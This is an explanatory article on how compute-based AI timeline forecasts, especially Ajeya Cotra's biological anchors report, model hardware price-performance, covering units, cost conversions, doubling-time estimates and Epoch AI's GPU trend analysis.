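# Hardware price-performance assumptions in compute-based AI timeline forecasts

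## What is hardware price-performance, and why do AI timeline forecasts need it?

Hardware price-performance is the amount of computing that a unit of money buys. It has risen throughout the history of electronic computers, and forecasters of advanced AI have long relied on that rise because training AI models takes enormous numbers of arithmetic operations, which cost money. If a forecaster can estimate how much arithmetic it would take to train a very capable system, then when such a system could exist depends partly on when that much arithmetic will cost no more than a company or government will spend.

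In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan 2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described a 1990s tradition of forecasting AI from hardware prices, which she associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. These writers estimated the computing power of the human brain, followed the falling price of computers, and expected human-level AI around the time when a machine as powerful as a brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their predicted dates were usually between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this was too early because they had left out most of the cost, which is the cost of finding the program for such a computer to run. Modern AI developers find the program by training, in which a model attempts a task many times and a procedure adjusts it after each attempt. Training takes far more computation than running the finished model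 once, so Cotra set out to estimate what it would cost.

Both kinds of forecast need an estimate of future hardware prices. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* notes that people often use the price trend to predict when the hardware for an AI mind might become cheap, so getting the trend wrong is one of the main ways such predictions can fail.

### The affordability equation

A compute-based forecast rests on one multiplication:

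affordable training compute in a year = dollars spent on the training run × FLOP per dollar

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. The forecaster compares affordable compute with a training requirement, which is the total number of FLOP needed to train the system in question. The forecast date is the first year in which affordable compute reaches the requirement.

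The requirement does not stand still. Researchers keep finding training methods that reach the same result with fewer operations, and forecasters call this algorithmic progress. Write R for the requirement with the methods of some starting year, and A for the factor by which methods have improved since. The condition then becomes:

dollars × FLOP per dollar ≥ R / A

Moving A to the left gives a product of three growing quantities. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts on the role of hardware in AI timeline forecasts, uses this form, and some writers call the product "effective compute". Because the three quantities are multiplied, a tenfold gain in any one brings the date forward as much as a tenfold gain in another. A forecaster can therefore get the right product even if the estimates of the individual quantities are wrong.

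The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's 2020 draft, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (the biological anchors report). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra based her estimates of the computation needed for training on biological comparisons, including the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32 and the computation all nervous systems performed over evolution. She then projected hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic progress to estimate when a developer could afford that much computation. In her hardware projection, FLOP per dollar rises from a set starting level, doubling about every 2.5 years, and levels off after growing roughly a millionfold.

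Karnofsky estimated in *Forecasting transformative AI* that in 2021, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days or months of thought would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The projected date is when the falling cost of training meets the rising amount that AI laboratories can pay.

The date when someone can afford to train a transformative model is only a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive, as Cotra told Filan. Several specialised models might together transform the economy before anyone can afford to train a single large one. Or developers might be able to afford the compute but still lack the data and training environments. Cotra's estimates of the compute required also spanned about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), far more than any plausible disagreement about chip prices. However,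 anyone can check assumptions about hardware prices against the market a few years later.

Compute-based forecasts do not have to rely on comparisons with the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes how the original AI Futures Model forecast the arrival of an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecasters estimated the effective compute such an AI would require using the research organisation METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete. Such a forecast still needs an assumption about how fast compute will grow, which depends partly on price-performance.

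### The units

FLOP (floating-point operations) measures an amount of computational work, and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures a chip's speed, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. The spelling "FLOPS" is ambiguous because some writers use it as the plural of FLOP and others use it to mean FLOP/s. A petaflop/s-day is an amount of work, despite the "per second" in its name. It equals 1e15 operations per second (1e15 means a 1 followed by 15 zeros) sustained for a day, or about 8.6e19 FLOP.

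Price-performance can be measured in FLOP/s per dollar or FLOP per dollar. FLOP/s per dollar is a chip's speed divided by its purchase price. Most hardware datasets report this measure because both numbers are easy to look up. FLOP per dollar is the number of useful training operations that one dollar buys, after the forecaster accounts for idle capacity, the chip's lifetime and its running costs. The affordability equation uses FLOP per dollar, so a forecaster who takes a FLOP/s per dollar trend from a dataset has to convert it, which requires further assumptions.

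A chip's datasheet gives its peak speed, which it would reach only on a perfectly balanced workload. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real training run achieves. The appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute* attributes much of the loss to arithmetic units waiting for data, because memory and the links between chips cannot deliver numbers as fast as the chip can multiply them. Imperfect software and work that does not divide evenly among thousands of chips lower utilisation further. Cotra assumed a utilisation of about one third in 2020. By 2022 she thought that something like 50% was realistic, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023), which compares her inputs with those from a forecasting tournament. With that revision, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much useful computation on the same chip.

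The count also depends on precision, the number of bits the computer uses to store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, BF16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less time to move, so a chip can process more of them per second. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on the growth of training systems, counts roughly twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16. But an FP8 operation is less precise than an FP32 one, and the higher speed does not help a developer who cannot train a given model in FP8. A price-performance trend that switches from one format to another therefore combines improvements in chips with a change in what counts as an operation.

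Manufacturers also advertise speeds "with sparsity", which are twice the ordinary, or dense, speeds. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, introduced this feature with its A100 in 2020. If two out of every four neighbouring numbers in a table of model weights are zero, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time. The advertised speed counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. Large training runs normally use dense tables, in which most numbers are not zero, so the dense speed is the relevant one. Comparing an old chip's dense speed with its successor's sparse speed overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

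A similar problem arises with the multiply-accumulate, a step in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that some writers count it as one operation and others as two. That factor of two is small in a forecast that spans many orders of magnitude, but it can matter a good deal in a dispute over whether prices halve every two years or every three.

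### From a chip's price to FLOP per dollar

For a chip that its user buys, the conversion is:

FLOP per dollar = peak speed × utilisation × seconds of service life / total cost

A hypothetical chip has a dense peak speed of 1e15 FLOP/s, costs $20,000 and lasts four years in a data centre that achieves 40% utilisation.

1. The useful speed is 1e15 × 0.4 = 4e14 FLOP/s.
2. Four years contain about 1.26e8 seconds, so over its life the chip performs about 5e22 useful operations.
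3. Dividing by $20,000 gives about 2.5e18 FLOP per dollar.

The same chip offers 1e15 / 20,000 = 5e10 FLOP/s per dollar. Its FLOP per dollar is about 50 million times larger, a factor equal to the service life in seconds times the utilisation. As long as lifetime, utilisation and running costs per dollar of hardware stay the same, both measures grow at the same rate, so a trend in one can stand in for a trend in the other. But the level of FLOP per dollar depends on the assumed service life, and halves if that is two years instead of four, perhaps because newer chips will make this one uneconomic.

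The calculation so far leaves out power and networking. Suppose the chip draws one kilowatt around the clock at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity adds about $4,200 over four years and lowers the result to 2.1e18. If the chip's share of servers, cables, switches and buildings adds another $20,000, the result drops to 1.1e18, less than half the figure from the purchase price alone. Electricity is usually the smaller of the two additions. *Transformative AI and Compute* estimates electricity at $6,800 a year for equipment that costs $200,000 to $300,000 (labeled an A100, though the price and 6.5-kilowatt draw fit a whole server with several such chips). Over four years, that is roughly a tenth of the purchase price.

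For a rented chip the service life drops out:

FLOP per dollar = peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 / hourly price

At a hypothetical rent of $2 an hour, the same chip yields 4e14 × 3,600 / 2 = 7.2e17 FLOP per dollar. The rent has to cover electricity, buildings, staff, idle hours and the owner's profit, so it is a convenient all-in price, but a large buyer can avoid paying the owner's margin. To match the figure of 2.5e18 based on purchase price alone, the rent would have to be about 57 cents an hour. Cotra's 2020 estimate started from a rental price, and according to Hadshar, she later judged that big companies pay a third to a half of the rate she had used.

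The spending term in the affordability equation should include only the part of a chip's life that the training run uses, because FLOP per dollar spreads the chip's cost over its whole life. A billion dollars buys 50,000 of the invented chips, which perform 2.5e27 useful operations over four years. A three-month training run gets a sixteenth of that, about 1.6e26. A forecaster who starts from the purchase cost of a whole cluster therefore has to include the length of the run as another factor. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast, lists run length as a separate term for this reason and notes that Cotra's model did not include it.

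### Doubling times and growth rates

Some authors state the pace of improvement as a doubling time and others as yearly growth. If price-performance doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year and increases tenfold in about 3.32 × T years. The price of a given amount of compute halves every T years.

| Doubling time (years) | Growth per year | Years to a tenfold gain | Gain over 20 years |
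|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.50× | 5.6 | about 3,500× |
| 2.1 | 1.39× | 7.0 | about 740× |
| 2.5 | 1.32× | 8.3 | 256× |
| 3.5 | 1.22× | 11.6 | about 53× |
| 4.1 | 1.18× | 13.6 | about 29× |

Small differences in the yearly rates compound into the large differences in the last column. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* also expresses growth in orders of magnitude per year, so a doubling time of two years becomes 0.151. Authors also differ over whether they correct for inflation. When general prices rise, growth measured in constant dollars is somewhat faster than growth measured in unadjusted prices.

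Given growth rates, the affordability equation yields a date. Suppose that a transformative model would need 1e30 FLOP with present methods, that a developer will spend $1 billion on the run, and that a dollar buys 2.5e18 FLOP. The developer can then afford 2.5e27 FLOP, which is too little by a factor of 400, or about 8.6 doublings. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, spending doubles every two years, and better algorithms halve the requirement every three years, the gap shrinks by 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.33 = 1.23 doublings per year and closes in seven years. If price-performance stopped improving, the other two trends would take a little over ten years to close the gap.

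## What did the biological anchors report assume?

Ajeya Cotra's best guess was that a dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP in 2025, that the price of a FLOP would then halve every 2.5 years, and that FLOP per dollar would level off at 1e24. She used 2020 dollars, so the halving time is adjusted for inflation.

Cotra gave the training requirement a probability distribution spanning many orders of magnitude, but for hardware she used a single starting level, halving time and ceiling. Her model's probabilities therefore reflect uncertainty about how much compute a transformative system needs, but not about what that compute will cost.

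Cotra considered alternatives to some of her best guesses. Hadshar mentions a conservative forecast in which the most expensive training run of 2025 costs $300 million, against $1 billion in the best guess. This lower spending reduces affordable compute as much as a 4.3-year delay in the fall of hardware prices would. The "most aggressive" and "most conservative" hardware figures that Hadshar sets beside Cotra's come from the forecasting tournament rather than from Cotra, and show how uncertain a typical forecaster there was.

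Cotra wrote the projection in 2020 but started it in 2025. Epoch AI explains that she expected training runs to grow very fast between those years and more slowly afterwards, so she began her long-run curves at the expected slowdown. The starting year makes little difference for hardware prices, because she used the same rate before and after 2025. She estimated 1e17 FLOP per dollar for 2020, which becomes 4e17 by 2025 after two doublings.

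### Where the starting level came from

The figure for 2020 started from a single chip, NVIDIA's V100. In remarks that Hadshar quotes, Cotra later explained that she had taken a rental price of about $1 an hour and assumed that training runs achieved about a third of the chip's peak speed. The V100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 1.25e14 FLOP/s, which is enough to rebuild the estimate:

1. A third of the peak is about 4.2e13 useful FLOP/s.
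2. Over the 3,600 seconds of an hour, the chip performs about 1.5e17 useful operations.
3. At $1 an hour, a dollar buys 1.5e17 FLOP.

This is 50% more than the 1e17 in the report. Cotra would have needed a rent of $1.50 or a utilisation of 22% to get exactly 1e17. At her rate of improvement, a factor of 1.5 takes about 18 months, so the gap is small compared with the other uncertainties but larger than a figure as precise-looking as "4e17" suggests.

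AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II, also illustrates the figure. Cotra put its training compute at about 1.3e23 FLOP, and *Transformative AI and Compute* gives the cost of its final training run as roughly $1 million, the highest then known for a published model. That works out to 1.3e17 FLOP per dollar. The agreement is probably not independent evidence, because Cotra likely priced AlphaStar with the same assumptions about chips and rental prices.

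The starting level also depends on the choice of precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, the V100's peak is about 1.6e13 FLOP/s, and the same three steps would give about 1.9e16 FLOP per dollar, well below Cotra's figure. Her estimate therefore makes sense only for training in 16-bit formats. According to Hadshar, she also counted a future switch from 16-bit to 8-bit operations as a gain of about a factor of two, along with savings from chip designs that move less data. A FLOP in her model is whatever operation developers use for training at the time. A dataset that tracks the price of 32-bit operations measures something narrower, so the two doubling times could differ without contradicting each other.

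### The path to the ceiling

*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* says Cotra's biological anchors report assumes that hardware improves at a steady exponential rate. But *Transformative AI and Compute* says she modelled hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress all as logistic curves. A logistic curve grows exponentially while it is far below its ceiling, then flattens as it approaches it.

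With Cotra's numbers, the logistic curve is very nearly:

FLOP per dollar = E / (1 + E / 1e24), where E = 4e17 × 2^((year − 2025) / 2.5)

E is what FLOP per dollar would be without a ceiling. While E is far below 1e24, the denominator is almost exactly 1 and the ceiling has no visible effect. When E reaches 1e24, the denominator is 2 and the logistic curve is at half the ceiling.

FLOP per dollar has to grow by a factor of 2.5 million from its starting level to reach 1e24. That takes a little over 21 doublings, or 53 years, so an exponential without a ceiling gets there around 2078. Instead of a logistic curve, a forecaster could use a hard cap, letting the exponential run until 2078 and then holding it flat. The two differ most in that year, when the hard cap gives twice the FLOP per dollar of the logistic curve. That difference is one doubling, or about 2.5 years of progress.

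The table follows both curves and uses the logistic one to price a training run of 1e30 FLOP, in 2020 dollars.

| Year | Doublings since 2025 | FLOP per dollar without a ceiling | FLOP per dollar on the logistic curve | Cost of 1e30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 4.0e17 | 4.0e17 | $2.5 trillion |
| 2030 | 2 | 1.6e18 | 1.6e18 | $625 billion |
| 2040 | 6 | 2.6e19 | 2.6e19 | $39 billion |
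| 2050 | 10 | 4.1e20 | 4.1e20 | $2.4 billion |
| 2060 | 14 | 6.6e21 | 6.5e21 | $154 million |
| 2070 | 18 | 1.0e23 | 9.5e22 | $10.5 million |
| 2080 | 22 | 1.7e24 | 6.3e23 | $1.6 million |
| 2100 | 30 | 4.3e26 | 1.0e24 | $1.0 million |

The logistic curve is less than 1% below the exponential in 2060 and about 10% below it in 2070. The ceiling hardly matters before 2070, so it is reasonable to describe the curve as either exponential or logistic in a forecast about the middle of the century. But by 2100 the exponential is about 430 times higher.

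Epoch AI and *Transformative AI and Compute* both summarise the ceiling as a levelling off after six orders of magnitude of progress. The figure is 6.4 when measured from 4e17 in 2025 and seven when measured from 1e17 in 2020.

### What those prices mean for a training run

A training run of 1e30 FLOP is modest by the report's standards. It falls between the medians that Epoch AI reports for two of Cotra's anchors. The lifetime anchor, based on a human brain's computation up to age 32, has a median of about 1e28 FLOP. The short-horizon neural network anchor has a median of about 1e32 FLOP and assumes that a model with roughly the processing power of a brain can learn from tasks lasting between a second and about 15 minutes.

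With 2020 algorithms, the lifetime anchor's median compute estimate would cost $25 billion in 2025 and $24 million in 2050. The short-horizon median would cost $250 trillion in 2025, more than the world's annual economic output, and $244 billion in 2050. Costs would rise steeply if a model needed longer tasks to learn from. The medium-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave the most weight, has a median of about 3e34 FLOP, which would still cost $73 trillion in 2050.

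The ceiling matters most for the highest compute requirements, because developers could not afford them until late in the century, if at all. At the ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar, the long-horizon anchor's median requirement of 1e37 FLOP costs $10 trillion. Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. Starting from an American GDP of about $21 trillion in 2020, the cap reaches about $2.2 trillion in 2100. Under her assumptions, cheaper hardware alone would therefore not make such a run affordable by 2100, and better algorithms would have to reduce the requirement by a factor of about 4.5. The evolution anchor's median requirement of 1e41 FLOP costs $100 quadrillion at the ceiling, so better algorithms would have to reduce it by a factor of tens of thousands.

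Cotra expected developers to spend more each year, so they could afford smaller training requirements before hardware prices fell enough to fit today's budgets. She assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on the largest run of 2025 and that this sum would double every two years. At her prices, $1 billion buys 4e26 FLOP in 2025, and a run of 1e30 FLOP needs 2,500 times as much. Without any improvement in algorithms, a developer could afford that run after about twelve and a half years, in 2037, for about $77 billion. Higher spending contributes a factor of 77 to the 2,500-fold increase and cheaper hardware a factor of 32, so hardware prices account for somewhat less than half of the increase, counted in doublings.

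### The revision of 2022

In August 2022, Cotra raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 from 4e17 to about 3.8e18. Hadshar quotes the three corrections behind the change:

- The V100 was the wrong chip. It had come out in 2018, by Cotra's account, and was on its way out by 2020. NVIDIA's A100, which reached the market in late 2020 just after her report, delivered two to three times as much performance per dollar.
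- Large companies pay two to three times less for compute than the $1 an hour she had assumed for a V100.
- Utilisation had risen from about a third to perhaps 50%, which is a factor of 1.5.

Multiplying the middle values gives a total correction of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. This raises the 2020 level from 1e17 to 9.4e17, and two doublings bring it to about 3.8e18 in 2025. The low ends of both ranges give a total correction of 6 and a 2025 level of 2.4e18, while the high ends give 13.5 and 5.4e18.

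The revised level for 2020, 9.4e17 FLOP per dollar, implies a rental price of about 60 cents an hour for an A100, which is quite low. The chip has a peak of 3.12e14 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, so at 50% utilisation it performs about 5.6e17 useful FLOP an hour.

Only the first correction concerns chip quality, and part of it comes from dating. Cotra said that the V100 was a better basis for a 2018 or 2019 estimate than for a 2020 one. At her own rate of improvement, one or two years of progress would account for a factor of between 1.3 and 1.7. The rest of the two- to threefold correction reflects the A100's improvement beyond her trend. Before she finished the report, a technical adviser told her that the A100 was substantially more powerful than the V100. She counted this as evidence for a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years rather than 3.5 years, but still based her curve's starting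 point on the V100.

The other two corrections have little bearing on how fast prices will fall. A bulk discount lowers the price a large company pays, but it speeds up the decline only if the discount keeps growing. Utilisation has a limit, since a chip that already does useful work half the time can at most double its output. Cotra therefore treated the whole revision as a single upward step and kept the 2.5-year halving time.

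A factor of 9.5 equals 3.25 doublings, or about eight years at that halving time. The forecast therefore reaches every price eight years sooner, as long as the curve is well below its ceiling. A run of 1e30 FLOP would cost about $260 billion in 2025 instead of $2.5 trillion, about $4 billion in 2040 instead of $39 billion, and about $260 million in 2050 instead of $2.4 billion. If the ceiling stays at 1e24, the exponential reaches it around 2070, and hardware has 18 doublings left after 2025 instead of 21.

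Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 in the same update. The higher level of FLOP per dollar was one of several reasons, some unrelated to prices. For instance, she had come to think that an AI able to automate most machine learning research and engineering would count as transformative.

The revision also brought Cotra's estimate close to an outside one. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* cites an Epoch AI figure of 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar for the best available chip, and predicts that Cotra's 2025 number will be more accurate than the tournament's.

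### How far Cotra trusted these numbers

Cotra had warned in the original report that a correction of this sort was likely. Hadshar quotes her as saying that, of all her quantitative estimates, the hardware forecasts were most likely to be "knowably mistaken". Most of her other estimates were far more uncertain in absolute terms, but a few weeks of reading would not settle a question like how much compute a transformative model would need, which nobody knows. In contrast, she believed that semiconductor professionals regularly wrote detailed forecasts of short- and medium-term chip prices, and she had not read them or interviewed any hardware experts on the question. She expected that a conversation with one could easily change her mind.

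The errors she corrected in 2022 fit that description. Someone who knew the market in 2020 could have told her that large buyers paid less than $1 an hour and that a better chip was about to replace the V100. The rise in utilisation was harder to foresee.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* connects the weakness to how Cotra divided her time. She had said that she spent most of it on the distribution of training requirements and relatively little on price-performance, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend, so the commenter was not surprised to disagree with her on those three. The division was defensible for a first attempt, because the anchors' medians alone differ by 13 orders of magnitude, while the 2022 revision moved the hardware level by only one.

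Cotra was most confident in her price forecast until about 2040, and beyond that she thought it much murkier and likely to be wrong. Only six of the 21 doublings on the way to the ceiling fall before 2040, and a good part of the timeline forecast depends on the later ones. In Epoch AI's summary, her model gives a probability of about 47% that the compute for a transformative model becomes affordable before 2050 and about 78% before 2100. At least 31 of those 78 percentage points therefore depend on prices in a period for which she had little faith in her curve.

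Cotra said she would bet on effective FLOP per dollar eventually rising past the assumed plateau of 1e24, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. She thought the gains could come from unforeseen improvements to silicon or from a different kind of hardware, such as optical computing.

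## Why a doubling time of two and a half years?

When Cotra chose a doubling time of 2.5 years in 2020, she could have extended either of two past rates of improvement in computer price-performance. Moore's law, which she took to mean a doubling every one to two years, had described growth reasonably well until the mid-2000s. But she estimated that effective FLOP per dollar had doubled only every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018. Over twenty years, FLOP per dollar would grow about 10,000-fold if it doubled every 1.5 years, 256-fold at her chosen rate, and 53-fold if it doubled every 3.5 years.

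*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes her reasons. She thought the recent, slower trend was, other things being equal, more informative than older data, and fairly likely to reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of technology, so she did not want to extrapolate from ten years of slow progress over a period several times as long. She also took the A100's advantage over the V100 as a sign that the slow period might be ending.

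*Transformative AI and Compute* reproduces a chart from her report that shows the changes of technology, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. Each technology took over when it became cheaper than its predecessor for the same work. If another such change happens in the next fifty years, price-performance will improve faster on average than it does late in the life of one technology.

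Cotra's 2.5 years is the midpoint between 1.5 and 3.5 years, the middles of her ranges for the fast and slow trends, though she did not derive it from a formula. It equals 0.40 doublings per year, which is closer to the slow trend's 0.29 than to the fast trend's 0.67. A forecaster would get the same figure by averaging these two rates with about 70% of the weight on the slow, more recent trend.

She also listed improvements she could foresee. Hadshar quotes her as expecting a one-time gain of about sixfold within five to ten years from specialising chips for deep learning. *Transformative AI and Compute* gives the other factors, over roughly twenty years: a threefold gain from better transistors, and twofold gains each from spreading research costs over longer product cycles, from chips that take longer to become obsolete, and from larger-scale, more optimised production. Multiplied together,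 these come to 144-fold, or one doubling every 2.8 years. Reaching 256-fold would require a further factor of 1.8 from sources she had not listed.

The commenter who quoted Cotra's reasons thought 2.5 years too optimistic and expected prices to halve every three to four years, or more slowly. The commenter gave only about a 20% chance that the trend would become robustly faster within twenty years and then hold that pace for another thirty. The commenter attributed the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so manufacturers could raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. Since then, the speed of a single processor core has risen more slowly.

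This cause matters less for AI training, which spreads its arithmetic over thousands of small units working in parallel. One reply in the same thread suggested that specialised chips, better networking and shorter number formats could make the price of AI compute fall faster than that of compute in general, perhaps for ten years.

The commenter had a stronger case in calling the A100 argument particularly weak, because that argument compares only two chips. Cotra later reported a two- to threefold gain, which means a doubling every 1.3 to 2 years if it took two years, but every 1.9 to 3 years if it took three.

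### The record available in 2020

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reviews the main long-run studies, which measured different things. In a 2001 study, the economist William Nordhaus examined the cost of computing over the previous century and a half. He converted each machine's speed into "standard operations" per second, a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications, and adjusted prices for consumer inflation. He found that performance per dollar had grown by 55% a year since 1940, doubling every 1.6 years. Growth ranged from under 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s to around 80% after 1980.

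Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom fitted trends to a dataset of processor prices for their 2008 roadmap on emulating whole brains. Performance per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years when they measured speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second, where an instruction can be any basic step, such as moving or comparing a number). When they used FLOPS on LINPACK, a benchmark in which the computer solves systems of linear equations, it grew tenfold every 7.7 years (with an interval of 6.5 to 9.2), which is a doubling every 2.3 years.

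Muehlhauser and Rieber extended another MIPS series to 2014 and found growth of 14.2 orders of magnitude over 74 years, or a doubling every 1.6 years. This closely matches Nordhaus's result, but both series draw heavily on data that the roboticist Hans Moravec collected, so the match is weaker support than it looks.

The evidence for a slowdown came from graphics processors. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) collected launch prices and theoretical peak speeds, mostly from Wikipedia, for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors. It estimated that the best 32-bit performance per dollar on the market was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or doubling every 3.0 to 4.8 years.

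As a check, they used archived pages from Passmark, a website that collects benchmark results and current prices. From each page's list of the 50 most cost-effective GPUs, they took the 95th percentile, because the very highest scores appeared and disappeared in a way that suggested errors. This series doubled every 3.7 years. Neither dataset showed a slowdown between 2011 and 2017, so the slowdown from the long-run trend had happened before 2011.

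AI Impacts returned to the question in *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), using theoretical peak speeds over thirteen years. The price per FLOPS fell at a rate of tenfold every 17 years for 32-bit operations, every 10 years for 16-bit operations and every 5 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds, which multiply and add in one step.

| Study | Machines | Measure of speed | Years to a tenfold gain | Doubling time (years) |
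|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, since 1940 | Computers of all kinds | Standard operations | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 1940–2014 | Mostly CPUs in later years | MIPS | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, to 2008 | CPUs | MIPS | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, to 2008 | CPUs | FLOPS on LINPACK | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Best-value GPUs | Peak 32-bit FLOPS | 10–16 | 3.0–4.8 |
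| AI Impacts, 2017 | Best-value GPUs | Passmark score | 12 | 3.7 |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | GPUs | Peak 32-bit FLOPS | 17 | 5.1 |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | GPUs | Peak 16-bit FLOPS | 10 | 3.0 |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | GPUs | Peak 16-bit fused multiply-adds | 5 | 1.5 |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the apparent slowdown comes from comparing different measures of speed. The fastest long-run rates are based on instructions per second (MIPS), while the recent studies use floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). Sandberg and Bostrom measured both and found a doubling time of 1.7 years for MIPS and 2.3 years for FLOPS. Forecasting AI training costs requires the FLOPS figure, so the relevant historical doubling time was closer to 2.3 years than to Moore's law.

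The 2019 results differ by more than a factor of three, depending on which operation the researchers counted. Chip designers were adding circuits for 16-bit arithmetic and then for fused multiply-adds, so the number of those operations per second grew much faster than 32-bit speed. The fused multiply-add trend is the fastest of the three and the most relevant, because neural networks consist largely of multiplications followed by additions. It is also the least dependable for a long forecast, because a manufacturer can add such circuits to a chip only once. Epoch AI considers the trend's nine data points too few to inspire confidence, and lists the doubling time as 1.8 years instead of the 1.5 implied by AI Impacts' rounded figure.

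A GPU series leaves out the gain from moving from CPUs to GPUs because it starts after users made that move, and a CPU-only series leaves it out too. Only a dataset that follows the cheapest machine of any kind includes both the steady improvement within a technology and the jump to the next one, and Cotra's argument from changes of technology depends on that jump.

Prices are also hard to compare because sellers change what they charge over a chip's life. AI Impacts' series from specifications uses launch prices where available, while the Passmark series uses the price on the day someone archived the page, so it may include older chips at a discount. Rental prices follow a different trend. Between April 2015 and October 2017, the hourly price of one large Amazon CPU machine on a three-year contract fell from $1.17 to $0.62, a halving time of about 2.7 years. AI Impacts left out cloud computing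 because it cost far more per operation than buying a GPU, whereas Cotra took her starting level from a rental price.

Errors also matter more over a short period. If the total growth in Muehlhauser and Rieber's series were wrong by a factor of ten, the time to a tenfold gain would change from 5.2 to 5.6 years. The 2017 study found only three- to tenfold growth over eight to ten years, so the same error would be at least as large as the growth itself. AI Impacts found that benchmarks of the same name gave different results in different years, and that some sources reported "FLOPS" without explaining how they had measured them. In an accompanying post, *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, AI Impacts called the slowdown tentative. It also noted that current prices were often much lower than past trends would have predicted, even though progress looked slower, which might mean that someone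 had converted badly between measures.

The commenter who criticised Cotra cited a doubling time of 3.5 years from Median Group, a research group that had published its own GPU data in 2018. Epoch AI's table of earlier work lists the same group's estimate as 1.5 years. The discrepancy may be because, according to Epoch AI, the group corrected its estimates after Epoch AI found problems in them. The 3.5-year figure was a less reliable basis for a forecast than it seemed in 2020.

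### Epoch AI's test of 2022

Two years after Cotra's report, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI examined the GPU trend with a larger dataset. They merged Median Group's 223 GPUs with 413 from a 2019 academic study and removed duplicates. They also dropped chips from before 2006 because programmers could not yet use them for general computing and their speeds could not be checked against manufacturers' datasheets. This left 470 GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021.

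The doubling time was calculated from the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of FLOP/s per dollar, using peak 32-bit speeds. The analysis was repeated on several subsets of the data.

| GPUs | Number | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar (years) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 |
| Used in machine learning research | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 |
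| With 16-bit speeds | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69–3.62 |

The overall figure is almost exactly Cotra's. Raw speed doubled a little faster, every 2.31 years, which implies that the price of a GPU in the dataset rose by about 2% a year. The researchers had prices for only some chips, so they also checked the trend in speed across 1,848 GPUs and found it nearly identical.

The price-performance of the best-value GPUs improved significantly more slowly than that of the rest. This subset is the closest match to what AI Impacts had measured, and its doubling time of 2.95 years is close to the fast end of AI Impacts' range. Part of the earlier disagreement therefore came from comparing the best-value chips with average ones. AI developers can choose the best-value chips, so there is some case for using the slower figure.

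The 26 machine-learning GPUs show a faster trend. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu identified them from 75 papers describing milestone models. They suspected that researchers had moved to better chips as their budgets grew, which would make the trend look faster even if the hardware on sale had not changed. The subset is also small, and the interval for its doubling time includes both 2 and 3 years. Epoch AI's later *Chip performance per dollar* instead uses sales figures for 24 AI chips to address which chips developers use.

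Hobbhahn and Besiroglu concluded that a doubling time below 2 years or above 3 was implausible for the period. That also counts against Huang's law, the claim by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which implies a doubling time of 1.1 years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises the law for using a few recent NVIDIA designs and mixing number formats from FP16 down to FP4.

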